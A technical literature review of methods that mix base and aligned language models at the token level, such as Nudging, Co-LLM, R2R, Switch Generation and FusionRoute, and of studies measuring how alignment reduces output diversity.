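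The more often the nudging model stepped in, the worse the pair tended to do, especially when it wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. Frequent handoffs appear to be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause, since accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2 to 9 points when the researchers blocked further help once the nudging model's share of tokens reached 15%. They attribute the repeated handoffs to poor suggestions, which leave the base model with odd text to continue, making it uncertain again and triggering another handoff.

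Their own remedy, BlendIn, takes a weighted average of the two models' distributions at uncertain positions, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scored the same as Nudging on the full GSM8K test for all three model pairs tested, and its small gains on the other two benchmarks were within the margin of error.

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), the same three researchers found a different failure in models that had further training in one subject. They applied BlendIn-type guidance to Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model that scored 79.0% on GSM8K by itself. With Qwen3-8B as the guide, its score fell to 27.7%. In 61.3% of the outputs, the right answer appeared, but the guide had continued the text and a later number replaced it. Three other guides lowered the score by only about 3 points each, so the damage depends on the pairing of model and guide. The researchers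 also point out that a trigger based on uncertainty can't catch a model that is confidently wrong or confidently harmful.

Unusual instructions also cause trouble. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Gemma-2-27b made a partial attempt ("young, youthful, and yippee") and then repeated itself. The nudged version wrote only "You are a helpful assistant." OLMo-7b was uncertain at every token, so the small aligned model wrote the whole answer, which didn't follow the instruction either.

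### Greedy decoding and the missing diversity measure

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging with greedy decoding and did not measure diversity. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so the scores can't show whether a nudged model keeps the base model's variety.

The rule itself gives some reason for concern. At any position that Nudging hands over, every token has a probability below γ. Each token's −log p is therefore greater than −log γ, and so is their average, which is the entropy:

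H > −log γ

With γ at 0.3, each of these positions has an entropy above 1.20, or more than 3.3 effective options. Some of these positions will involve a choice of subject, like the earlier choice among twenty towns, and the aligned model makes that choice.

Under sampling, the base model's output could still vary wherever its top-1 probability is at or above the threshold. In the earlier example of four holiday destinations, the most likely has a probability of 0.4, so at a γ of 0.3 or 0.4 the base model samples the destination. Nudging therefore needn't remove all variety, but it hands many of the most open choices to the aligned model. Other researchers have since measured Nudging's diversity directly, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar setup to study the branching factor.

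### Successors that keep the uncertainty trigger

Some later methods also intervene where the model is uncertain, but without using an aligned model to supply the words. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGRO, which uses a reward model instead. GGRO starts a new segment of text wherever the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, usually 1.5 or 2.0. The language model first writes the segment greedily. GGRO then uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens to estimate how a different first token would change the reward. It inserts the most promising token, has the language model rewrite the rest of the segment, and repeats this up to eight times. It adds the version with the highest reward to the answer.

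The language model in these tests was already aligned, so GGRO adds to alignment training rather than replacing it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Best-of-64 means writing 64 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

| | Unaided | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Helpfulness score out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
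| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The gain is clearest on safety. Each harmful request was followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I can help with that," which makes a model much more likely to comply. An opening that looks purely stylistic can therefore determine whether an answer is safe. With a smaller model and a weaker reward model, GGRO's advantage mostly shrank, and on ARC-Challenge it only tied with best-of-64.

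Lin and Zhang also tested the trigger for handing over. Replacing entropy with the top-1 probability that Nudging uses raised the success rate of harmful requests from 26% to 32% and lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 95% to 91%, a difference of four questions out of 100. How often the method inserts tokens mattered more. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text and raised the success rate of harmful requests from 26% to 38%.

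Lin and Zhang did not compare GGRO directly with Nudging, because Nudging needs a second aligned model. They also did not measure diversity across answers. GGRO decodes greedily and keeps the highest-scoring segment, so it probably narrows the range of answers further.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, intervene more gently. At uncertain positions, they multiply the base model's probability for each leading candidate by e^(βV), where V is a trained model's estimate of how good the answer will be and β sets the strength of the adjustment. This shifts the base model's distribution without discarding it, so more than one candidate can remain likely.

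Choosing where to intervene by entropy worked better than choosing at random, choosing by the model's attention patterns, or intervening in the first few tokens. Intervening early was competitive on safety prompts but did worse on ordinary requests, which suggests that the choices that matter for helpfulness are spread through the answer. Qwen3 base models matched their aligned versions on most benchmarks when the method steered 20% to 40% of tokens, compared with 10% for Nudging. Llama-3 base models matched their aligned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty.

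A weak guide may be less certain of the next token than the model it guides. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this with a 4-million-parameter supervisor that accepts or rejects a larger model's tokens. The supervisor's decisions were often close to a coin toss. The paper's method, TUSA, multiplies the supervisor's confidence by a measure of how rare the proposed word is, and consults the supervisor only when the product is high compared with recent tokens. This skipped about half of the checks. On one safety benchmark, a judge model preferred TUSA's results to those of checking every token, by a net margin of 2.5 to 15.6 percentage points across five models.

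Weighting by rarity makes sense for safety, since a dangerous answer depends on its specific terms. But it would hinder diversity, because the base model would still choose common words like "the", while the supervisor would be most likely to take over on names and objects, which carry the variety of ideas.

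## Routers trained to decide which model writes next

A base model's uncertainty alone doesn't show whether it is choosing between two ways to open an answer or among twenty towns to recommend. A trained router might learn to distinguish these cases, because it can also use the proposed words and the model's internal state. But what it learns depends on what its training rewards, and researchers have mostly rewarded correct answers and low compute use.

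### Co-LLM: learning from likelihood

Nobody knows in advance which model should write each token, and labeling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for labels by treating the choice of model as a latent variable, meaning one that is not observed in the training data.

Co-LLM fine-tunes a small model on the task and pairs it with a larger or more specialized assistant, which it leaves unchanged. The paper calls the small model the base model, even though it is the tuned one. The assistant is often a plain pretrained model such as Llama-2-70b, so the pairing is much like the one in Nudging.

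At each position, the router calculates a probability d that the assistant should write the next token:

d = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the small model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and θ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probability of the next token y in a training answer is then a sum over both possible choices:

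P(y | prefix) = (1 − d) × P_small(y | prefix) + d × P_assistant(y | prefix)

Training adjusts θ and the small model together to make the training answers as likely as possible. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.1 under the small model and 0.6 under the assistant. If d is 0.2, the sum is 0.20, and if d is 0.8, it is 0.50. Training therefore raises d at positions like this one and lowers it where the small model gives the correct token the higher probability. When the system generates text, it compares d with a cut-off instead of using the sum, and the assistant writes the token if d is higher. Shen and colleagues choose the cut-off for each task on a small validation set.

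Co-LLM does use rough labels to initialize θ, but training can then depart from them. The labels mark the positions where the assistant's top token was correct and the small model's was not. The table compares Co-LLM with simpler ways of combining Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-70b. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, BioASQ asks biomedical questions, and AlpacaEval gives the share of open-ended answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

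| | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, fine-tuned | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 |
| Large model alone, not fine-tuned | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| Random choice at each token | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 46.3 |
| Token with the higher probability | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 | 64.1 |
| Router trained on the rough labels | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 | 56.7 |
| Co-LLM | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 | 71.9 |

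Random switching did worse than the small model alone on every test, so where the switches happen matters a lot. Keeping the rough labels fixed also did worse than letting training revise them. Fine-tuning the large model still gave better results on GSM8K (52.5) and AlpacaEval (78.6).

The router often had the small model write a template, such as the frame of a list or a formula, and the assistant fill in the facts or calculations, though nobody had specified this division. Switching for diversity requires a similar split, with a tuned model responsible for form and a pretrained one for content. It can also fail as one would expect of a pretrained model. In a recipe for kubdari, a Georgian dish, one bad token from the assistant led to an endless list of chopped herbs.

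Training a router to maximize likelihood could in principle favor variety. Suppose the training answers to a question about holidays are spread evenly over four destinations. A base model that gives each one a probability of 0.25 has an average −log p of 1.39. An aligned model that gives one destination 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an average of 3.46, so the router would learn to let the base model choose the destination. But if an aligned model had written the training answers, most would name the same place and the router would learn to favor the aligned model. Shen and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, so their results don't show whether Co-LLM preserves any variety.

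### CITER and R2R: looking past the next token

Co-LLM judges a choice by the next token alone, although a poor token may do its damage much later. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITER*, use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that depends on both the quality of the finished answer and the cost of producing it. They pair Qwen2-1.5b with Qwen2-72b. Finishing an answer to test every possible choice would be very expensive, so they label each position by comparing the models with a reference answer:

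1. If the small model predicts the reference token, the router should choose the small model.
2. If only the large model predicts it, the router should choose the large model.
3. If neither does, the small model's token goes into the text and the two models finish the answer together under the current router. The router should choose the small model if the final answer is correct, and the large model otherwise.

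The first two rules cover about 80% to 90% of tokens. An adjustable cut-off on the router's score determines how much of an answer the large model writes. CITER matched Co-LLM's accuracy with up to 27% less computation. The third rule accounts for much of its success. The full method matched the accuracy of a version that always chose the small model in cases covered by that rule, while using up to 42% less computation.

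The first two rules treat any departure from the reference as a mistake. If the reference recommends Maine, then "Duluth" is wrong. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, instead check whether a different token changes the meaning. They use two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and create their labels in four steps:

1. The large model writes an answer.
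2. The small model predicts each next token of that answer. Where its prediction matches, the label is "small".
3. Where it differs, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model compares this sentence with the original. If the difference is only one of expression, the token is neutral and the label is still "small". If the meaning, logic or conclusion has changed, the token is divergent and the label is "large".

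Writing "Let us" instead of "Let's" is a neutral difference. The difference is divergent in another example, where the large model writes that 9999² is hard to calculate and rewrites it, while the small model's token leads straight to a number.

| Type of question | Tokens that differed | Tokens that were divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Coding | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
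| All 7.6 million tokens | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences therefore left the reasoning unchanged. Fu and colleagues trained a 56-million-parameter router to predict the labels from only the small model's output. Across tests of mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, the pair averaged 46% accuracy, compared with 10% for the small model and 50% for the large one. The large model wrote 11% to 15% of the tokens. On the mathematics problems, the pair generated text 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone.

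When the researchers trained the router to hand over to the large model every token on which the two models differed, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 55% to 40%, although the large model wrote slightly more of the text. Presumably the router used the large model for some harmless differences. The router also needed more information than a measure of uncertainty. With only the small model's internal state as input, accuracy was 42%. Adding the proposed token raised it to 47%, and also adding the highest scores from the small model's distribution raised it to 55%.

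CITER and R2R pair small models with large ones to save computing, so they show what a router can learn but not how routing affects diversity. R2R's labels come close to the distinction between lexical and semantic diversity, since a neutral token changes only the wording. But R2R sends every divergent token to the large model to keep the answer on a single path. A router for diversity would have to let the base model take a new path whenever that path also led to a good answer. The third model would then have to judge whether the new sentence was good, which is harder than judging whether it meant the same thing.

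### Switch Generation: mixing stages of one model's training

Some trained routers pair a model from before alignment with one from after it. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024) uses a classifier to choose between a pretrained and an aligned model at each token, to make answers more factual. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, test a wider range of abilities, including diversity. Their method, Switch Generation, combines three training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model: pretrained, finetuned (after instruction tuning) and aligned (after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning).

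The router, or switcher, is itself a language model. It reads the prompt and the answer so far, with markers showing which model wrote each part, and names the model that should write next. Feng and colleagues create each of its training examples as follows:

1. Models chosen at random take turns to write a partial answer, which stops somewhere between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
2. Each of the three models adds one segment to that partial answer, which gives three versions.
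3. Models chosen at random continue each version 32 times.
4. The score of each version is the average score of its 32 continuations.
5. The model whose segment led to the highest average becomes the correct answer for the switcher to learn.

In symbols, the score for model i is

s_i = (1/32) × Σ score(continuation j of version i)

where the sum runs over the 32 continuations. A single example takes 96 continuations, and Feng and colleagues made 10,000 examples for each task, so the training data for one task required almost a million continuations. They trained one switcher on all the tasks together and also a separate switcher for each task.

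When the system answers a prompt, each chosen model writes 50 tokens before the switcher chooses again. The aligned model always writes the first and last segments. The switcher samples its choice of model instead of always taking the most likely one, so two answers to the same prompt can use different sequences of models.

| | Pretrained | Finetuned | Aligned | Switcher for all tasks | Switcher for each task |
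|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of movie reviews | 13.76 | 3.82 | 0.93 | 14.14 | 17.39 |
| Randomness of numbers (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Poems | 24.55 | 49.45 | 77.70 | 70.90 | 70.25 |
| Pluralism | 32.20 | 58.90 | 50.90 | 55.60 | 53.20 |

On movie reviews, alignment removed nearly all the measured diversity, and both switchers raised it above the pretrained model's level. The aligned model began and ended every review, so the extra variety came from what the other models wrote in between. This gives some support to the idea that an aligned model can write the opening without determining everything that follows.

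The score is a weak measure of diversity, though. For each movie, the researchers generated ten reviews, five with a plot summary in the prompt and five without, and averaged the distances between their embeddings. This doesn't measure the quality of the reviews. The highest score, 19.56, went to proxy tuning, which adjusts one model's predictions by the difference between two others' predictions. Proxy tuning got only 2.76% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 29.01% for the aligned model, so its reviews may have been poor despite their high score. Switching can also raise the score just by mixing the models' writing styles, since embedding distance reflects wording as well as substance.

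The aligned model scored about seven points higher than the switchers on poems, so the base model's contributions lowered quality there. The switchers did no better than the aligned model on the number test.

Switching did not lower reasoning scores. The task-specific switcher scored 59.6% on GSM8K, compared with 56.8% for the aligned model, though Feng and colleagues don't mark this gain as statistically significant. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 58.3%, compared with 38.1% for the best single model, the pretrained one. They report a significant improvement over the other methods on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it shouldn't fulfill, but they warn that models without safety training could override the aligned model's safeguards.

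It is less clear how much of this comes from training the switcher. Compared with choosing a model at random for each segment, the trained switcher raised GSM8K from 44.7% to 59.6% and TruthfulQA from 27.1% to 39.2%. On pluralism, which concerns the representation of different human values, random switching did slightly better, by 54.8 to 53.2. The five tasks in this comparison did not include movie reviews, so the variety in the reviews may come from mixing the models and not from the switcher's choices. Feng and colleagues also report that the switcher uses helpful sequences of models more often, but helpfulness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how often sequences occur (R² = 0.017).

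Segment length also limits what the results can show about stylistic tokens, because a 50-token segment is long enough for two or three sentences, and the model that writes it supplies the tone, structure and content together. Segments of 10, 20, 30 or 100 tokens did worse than 50-token segments on four of the five tasks. Pluralism was again the exception, and its best score was 56.8, at 20 tokens.

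### The limits of choosing between fixed models

A router of this kind can only choose among its models' outputs, however well it is trained. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when that is enough. The paper's experts are models specialized in mathematics, coding and following instructions, but the argument applies to any fixed set of models.

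They treat writing as a series of decisions, each of which can earn a reward. A policy is any rule for choosing the next token, and the optimal policy earns the most reward in total. The value of a prefix is the reward that the optimal policy could still earn from there. A known result, the performance difference lemma, states that a policy's total shortfall is the sum of the value it loses at each step. Suppose that at every possible prefix, at least one expert's next token loses no more than a small amount Δ. A router that always finds that expert then loses at most TΔ over an answer of T tokens:

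V_optimal − V_router ≤ T × Δ

This requirement, called the coverage condition, is demanding because it applies to every prefix, including strange ones that never appear in the training data. The theorem shows that it is not enough for the condition to hold only on good prefixes, such as those the optimal policy would generate. Even if some sequence of experts would produce a nearly optimal answer, no router given only the optimal policy's values can guarantee finding it.

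The proof constructs a set of problems in which any choice of expert earns nearly full reward for the first half of the answer. In the second half, the experts earn almost nothing unless the first half followed one particular sequence of choices. With two experts and an answer of 100 tokens, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences for the first half, about a quadrillion. The values don't help the router find the right one, because the optimal policy can write tokens that none of the experts would, and so can recover from prefixes where the experts cannot. Every router is limited to about half the available reward on at least one of these problems.

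The theorem is about guarantees, so a router over fixed models can still do well in practice. But the same problem can arise when switching between a base and an aligned model, because a prefix can look promising if an ideal writer could finish it well, even though neither model can.

FusionRoute's remedy is to let the router contribute to the text. The router is a language model that picks an expert and then adds its own log-probabilities to the expert's:

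log P_final = log P_router + log P_expert + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system can favor tokens that no expert ranks first. Xiong and colleagues show that the shortfall is small if this combined distribution is close to the optimal policy's. They first train the router to pick experts, using only positions where the experts' top tokens differ. They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, which teaches it to correct the experts where they are weak.

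The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions:

| | Llama-3 models | Gemma-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| One model fine-tuned on the same data | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| Router that only picks experts | 52.2% | 38.4% |
| FusionRoute | 56.6% | 42.6% |

Picking experts alone did slightly worse than fine-tuning a single model, which fits the theory. But the router in that row was also trained without the second stage, so the gap between the last two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the added log-probabilities.

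Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy and overall preference but not diversity, which their remedy could well reduce. Adding the router's log-probabilities to the expert's multiplies the probabilities, which tends to sharpen the distribution. For example, if the two models have the same distribution, the result is that distribution at a temperature of 0.5.

Examples of FusionRoute's behavior offer some support for separating style from content. On a general word problem, the router mostly gave phrases such as "According to", "Let's" and "So" to the instruction-following model, and the steps of the calculation to the mathematics and coding models. It learned this division without style labels. However, the evidence is only a handful of examples, and "So" can introduce a real step in an argument.

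### Why diversity is hard to train for

Unlike correctness, diversity can only be measured across a group of answers. An answer that recommends Duluth adds variety if the other nine recommend Maine, but not if they also recommend Duluth. A router that processes one answer at a time lacks the information to distinguish these cases.

Training a router on the average score of single answers can even discourage diversity. Suppose an answer about Maine scores 9.0 and an equally useful one about Duluth scores 8.9. A router that always leads to Maine averages 9.0, while one that splits its answers evenly between the two averages 8.95, so the reward favors repetition however small the difference in score. Switch Generation's formula has this property because it averages the scores of separate continuations. The 32 continuations could be scored as a group instead, but they all share the same partial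 answer, so the score would reflect only the diversity still possible after that point. If the partial answer had already named Maine, the group would contain no other destination.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, show that a router can learn from scores for whole groups. Their router makes one choice per prompt, picking one of 18 models to write a list of up to 50 answers. They score each list by its diversity coverage:

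diversity coverage = total quality of the distinct answers / highest possible total

The highest possible total assumes that every answer is different and has perfect quality. If the maximum quality score is 10, ten copies of an answer that scores 9 have a diversity coverage of 9%, because only one copy counts. Five distinct answers that score 7 each, followed by five repeats, reach 35%.

On open-ended prompts from real conversations, the best single model reached 23.8% and the trained router reached 26.3%. Always choosing the best model for each prompt would have given 33.0%, so the router achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. The router kept improving with more training data.

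Even for this simple choice, the researchers needed about 900,000 answers to create the labels, with 50 answers from each of 18 models for each of 1,000 prompts. A router that picks between two models at each of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes for a single answer. Training it would also require identifying which of its many decisions made the group of answers more varied.

What the router learned depended on how the researchers asked for answers. When they applied it to models that gave one answer at a time, its diversity coverage was 14.8%, compared with 18.5% for the best single model. A router trained on answers given one at a time reached 19.1%. This matters for token-level switching, which usually produces each answer separately.

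Choosing a metric is also difficult, because different metrics can favor different routers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best single model, which had only 1 billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers per prompt with an average quality of 3.0. A perfect choice of model for each prompt gave fewer distinct answers, 38.8, but their average quality was 4.5. A router trained to maximize the number of distinct answers would therefore have learned to prefer the worse lists. Switch Generation shows a similar conflict between its movie-review and number scores. A router trained on embedding distance could raise the distance by letting the base model write off-topic text.

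Wang and colleagues consider no single metric sufficient and evaluate their switching rules with 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They note that people want different balances of diversity and quality for different tasks. A trained router can have an adjustable cut-off, as Co-LLM, CITER and R2R do, but moving it changes only how often each model writes, not the criterion the router learned for switching. Wang and colleagues left learned routers for later work and used fixed rules, some based on uncertainty and others on the kind of word that comes next.

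## Sampling studies of what kind of diversity alignment removes

Several groups of researchers have sampled many complete answers from models before and after alignment and compared how much each set varies. This can show whether alignment changes only the style of answers. If it did, an aligned model's many answers to one open question would still contain different ideas. Comparisons on fixed text cannot test this, because they follow a single answer.

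### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They used 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, the base model and 12 from three lines of training that start from it. Think models reason in writing before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

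Each model did 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every prompt and removed the Think models' written reasoning, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Think and Instruct models. The effective number of answers is the Vendi score, which can be at most 16.

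| | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all tasks | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Effective number of answers, all tasks | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Lexical diversity, all tasks | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Embedding distance, stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lexical diversity, stories | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The aligned models used more varied wording to express less varied content, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if alignment affected only style. Sixteen stories with different plots should still be far apart in meaning even if they are all written in the same polite, tidy manner, yet the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The sampling temperature doesn't explain the drop. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, and the lower setting reduced the base model's embedding distance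 by only 11%.

The lexical result is less certain. It uses the corrected distinct-n score, which pools all the words in the 16 answers, so a model that repeats itself within each story scores low even if no two stories are alike. Base models often repeat themselves, which may account for some of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80. Lexical diversity also fell on five of the 15 tasks: two in mathematics, two in programming and one in summarization.

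Embedding distance also reflects style, so a similar style alone could reduce the distance between answers. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradict each other. On stories, the score from this check fell only slightly, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements. But the method compares the sentences in matching positions, so it can find contradictions between two versions of the same plot that differ only in pacing.

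### Losses at each stage of training

The Think and Instruct lines go through the same three stages but lose diversity at different points. The figures are percentages of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
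| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. In the first stage, Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked answers that came from two other models, while Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. But the two lines also differ in format and starting point, so the study can't isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity. Further training restored a median of 40% of the loss, which shows that some of it is reversible.

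RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity but did much worse on many tasks. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the similarity was in place after supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Olmo 3 and from Tülu 3, another family with public checkpoints. For most prompts, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The wording also became more alike, as measured by shared n-grams and Self-BLEU. The comparison left out base models, so it doesn't show how much similarity fine-tuning added.

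### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones

A model can lose diversity by making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect, which they call quality control, from narrowing among good answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured embedding distance twice: among all 16 answers (D_all), and among the correct ones only (D_correct), wherever there were at least two. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing is then

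narrowing share = (base D_correct − aligned D_correct) / (base D_all − aligned D_all)

The table shows this formula applied to their scores for the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| | All answers: base | All answers: Instruct | Correct only: base | Correct only: Instruct | Narrowing share |
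|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that didn't work. On the other five tasks, most of the loss remained after wrong answers were excluded. The paper's text gives 38% as the share of the loss on MBPP due to narrowing, but its scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so 38% appears to be the share due to quality control.

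A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think, on a scale from 0 to 1. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct.

These shares may understate the narrowing because the base and aligned averages cover different problems. The base model produces two correct answers mostly on easier problems, while the aligned models also do so on harder ones, which tend to allow more varied solutions.

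Variety among sampled answers can be useful even when every problem has a single solution. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80% because its wrong answers varied while its correct answers were the same. Voting raised Think's score by only 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered the scores of nearly all the models because the most common answer was often the misconception.

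Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't split their loss of diversity by correctness. The AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Some of the base model's variety must therefore come from poor stories, but the scores don't show how much.

### Characters, settings and genres

Labeling what happens in each story avoids some of the problems with embeddings. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model then read each story and gave one word for each of eight attributes: a summary, the main character's name, the location, the genre, the narrative structure, the cultural context, the kind of world and the imagery. Their diversity score is the average entropy of these labels:

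H = (1/8) × Σ H(labels for attribute c)

If every story takes place in a forest, the location contributes nothing to the score, however differently the stories describe the forest.

Springer and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models told less varied ones, so the gap widened with size. NoveltyBench had already reported this trend for ordinary prompts. Springer and colleagues also asked the models to brainstorm first, or to write as many as 32 different stories in one conversation. Writing the stories in one conversation helped more and stopped the decline with size for Llama, but neither method closed the gap with the base models.

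They attribute this to larger models imitating the fine-tuning data more closely, including its limited range of subjects. To test this, they fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics, so alignment data can directly narrow a model's choice of subject.

They then tried to separate the choice of subject from the rest of alignment. During pretraining, a model learns to write short tags, such as a location or a character, before each passage. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow the tags in its answers but doesn't train it on which tags to choose. When given a prompt, the model writes its own tags before answering.

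| 2.5-billion-parameter model | Story entropy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, writing no tags first | 7.01 |

The tags recovered about 85% of the lost entropy, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. This supports the hope behind token-level switching, that pretraining can determine what a model says while alignment determines how it says it. But the tags restored diversity by letting pretraining influence the choice of places, people and topics again. To do the same, a switching scheme has to have the base model write the content tokens where those choices occur.

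The entropy score may also count some of the base models' poor writing as diversity, because a rambling story can get unusual labels. The average doesn't show which attributes narrowed, and that matters because most readers would care more about losing variety in plots than in characters' names.

### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, view alignment more favorably. They argue that it replaces distributional pluralism, in which different answers contain different views, with Overton pluralism, in which each answer presents the range of reasonable views. On their account, answers become more alike, but each one contains more views.

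They sampled five answers per question from Llama-2-7b and its aligned version. One set has 434 questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. The other has 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice. Word overlap is the share of word stems that two answers have in common. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| | Disputed: base | Disputed: aligned | Open-ended: base | Open-ended: aligned |
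|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Words per answer | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |

Wording became more alike here, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity mostly rose. The two measures can disagree because word overlap compares answers with each other and doesn't penalize repetition within an answer. Long answers also share more words by chance, so some of the increase in overlap may come from length alone.

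Lake and colleagues compared the aligned model's answers with the base model's to see what the aligned model left out. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer's content an aligned answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that offered something new were usually unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly repeated what the aligned answer contained.

They also classified the answers to the disputed questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly picked one side, and its choice varied between samples. The aligned model presented both sides far more often, and did so consistently. Its answers therefore varied less, but a person who read only one would see more views.

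The coverage test could miss good ideas in bad answers because it rates the helpfulness of the whole base answer, not just the part missing from the aligned one. A 37-word reply with one original suggestion and a poor explanation would count as unhelpful, even though token-level switching is meant to recover such suggestions. Five samples are also too few to find rare ideas reliably, since an idea that appears in 2% of base answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing among five.

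### How both accounts can hold

If ten base-model answers about a summer trip each recommended a different place, and ten aligned answers all listed the same six of those places, measures that compare answers would find the aligned set almost uniform. But each reader of an aligned answer would get six suggestions instead of one, as Lake and colleagues would expect. The aligned answers would omit four of the base model's places, and whether that matters depends on whether those four were good suggestions.

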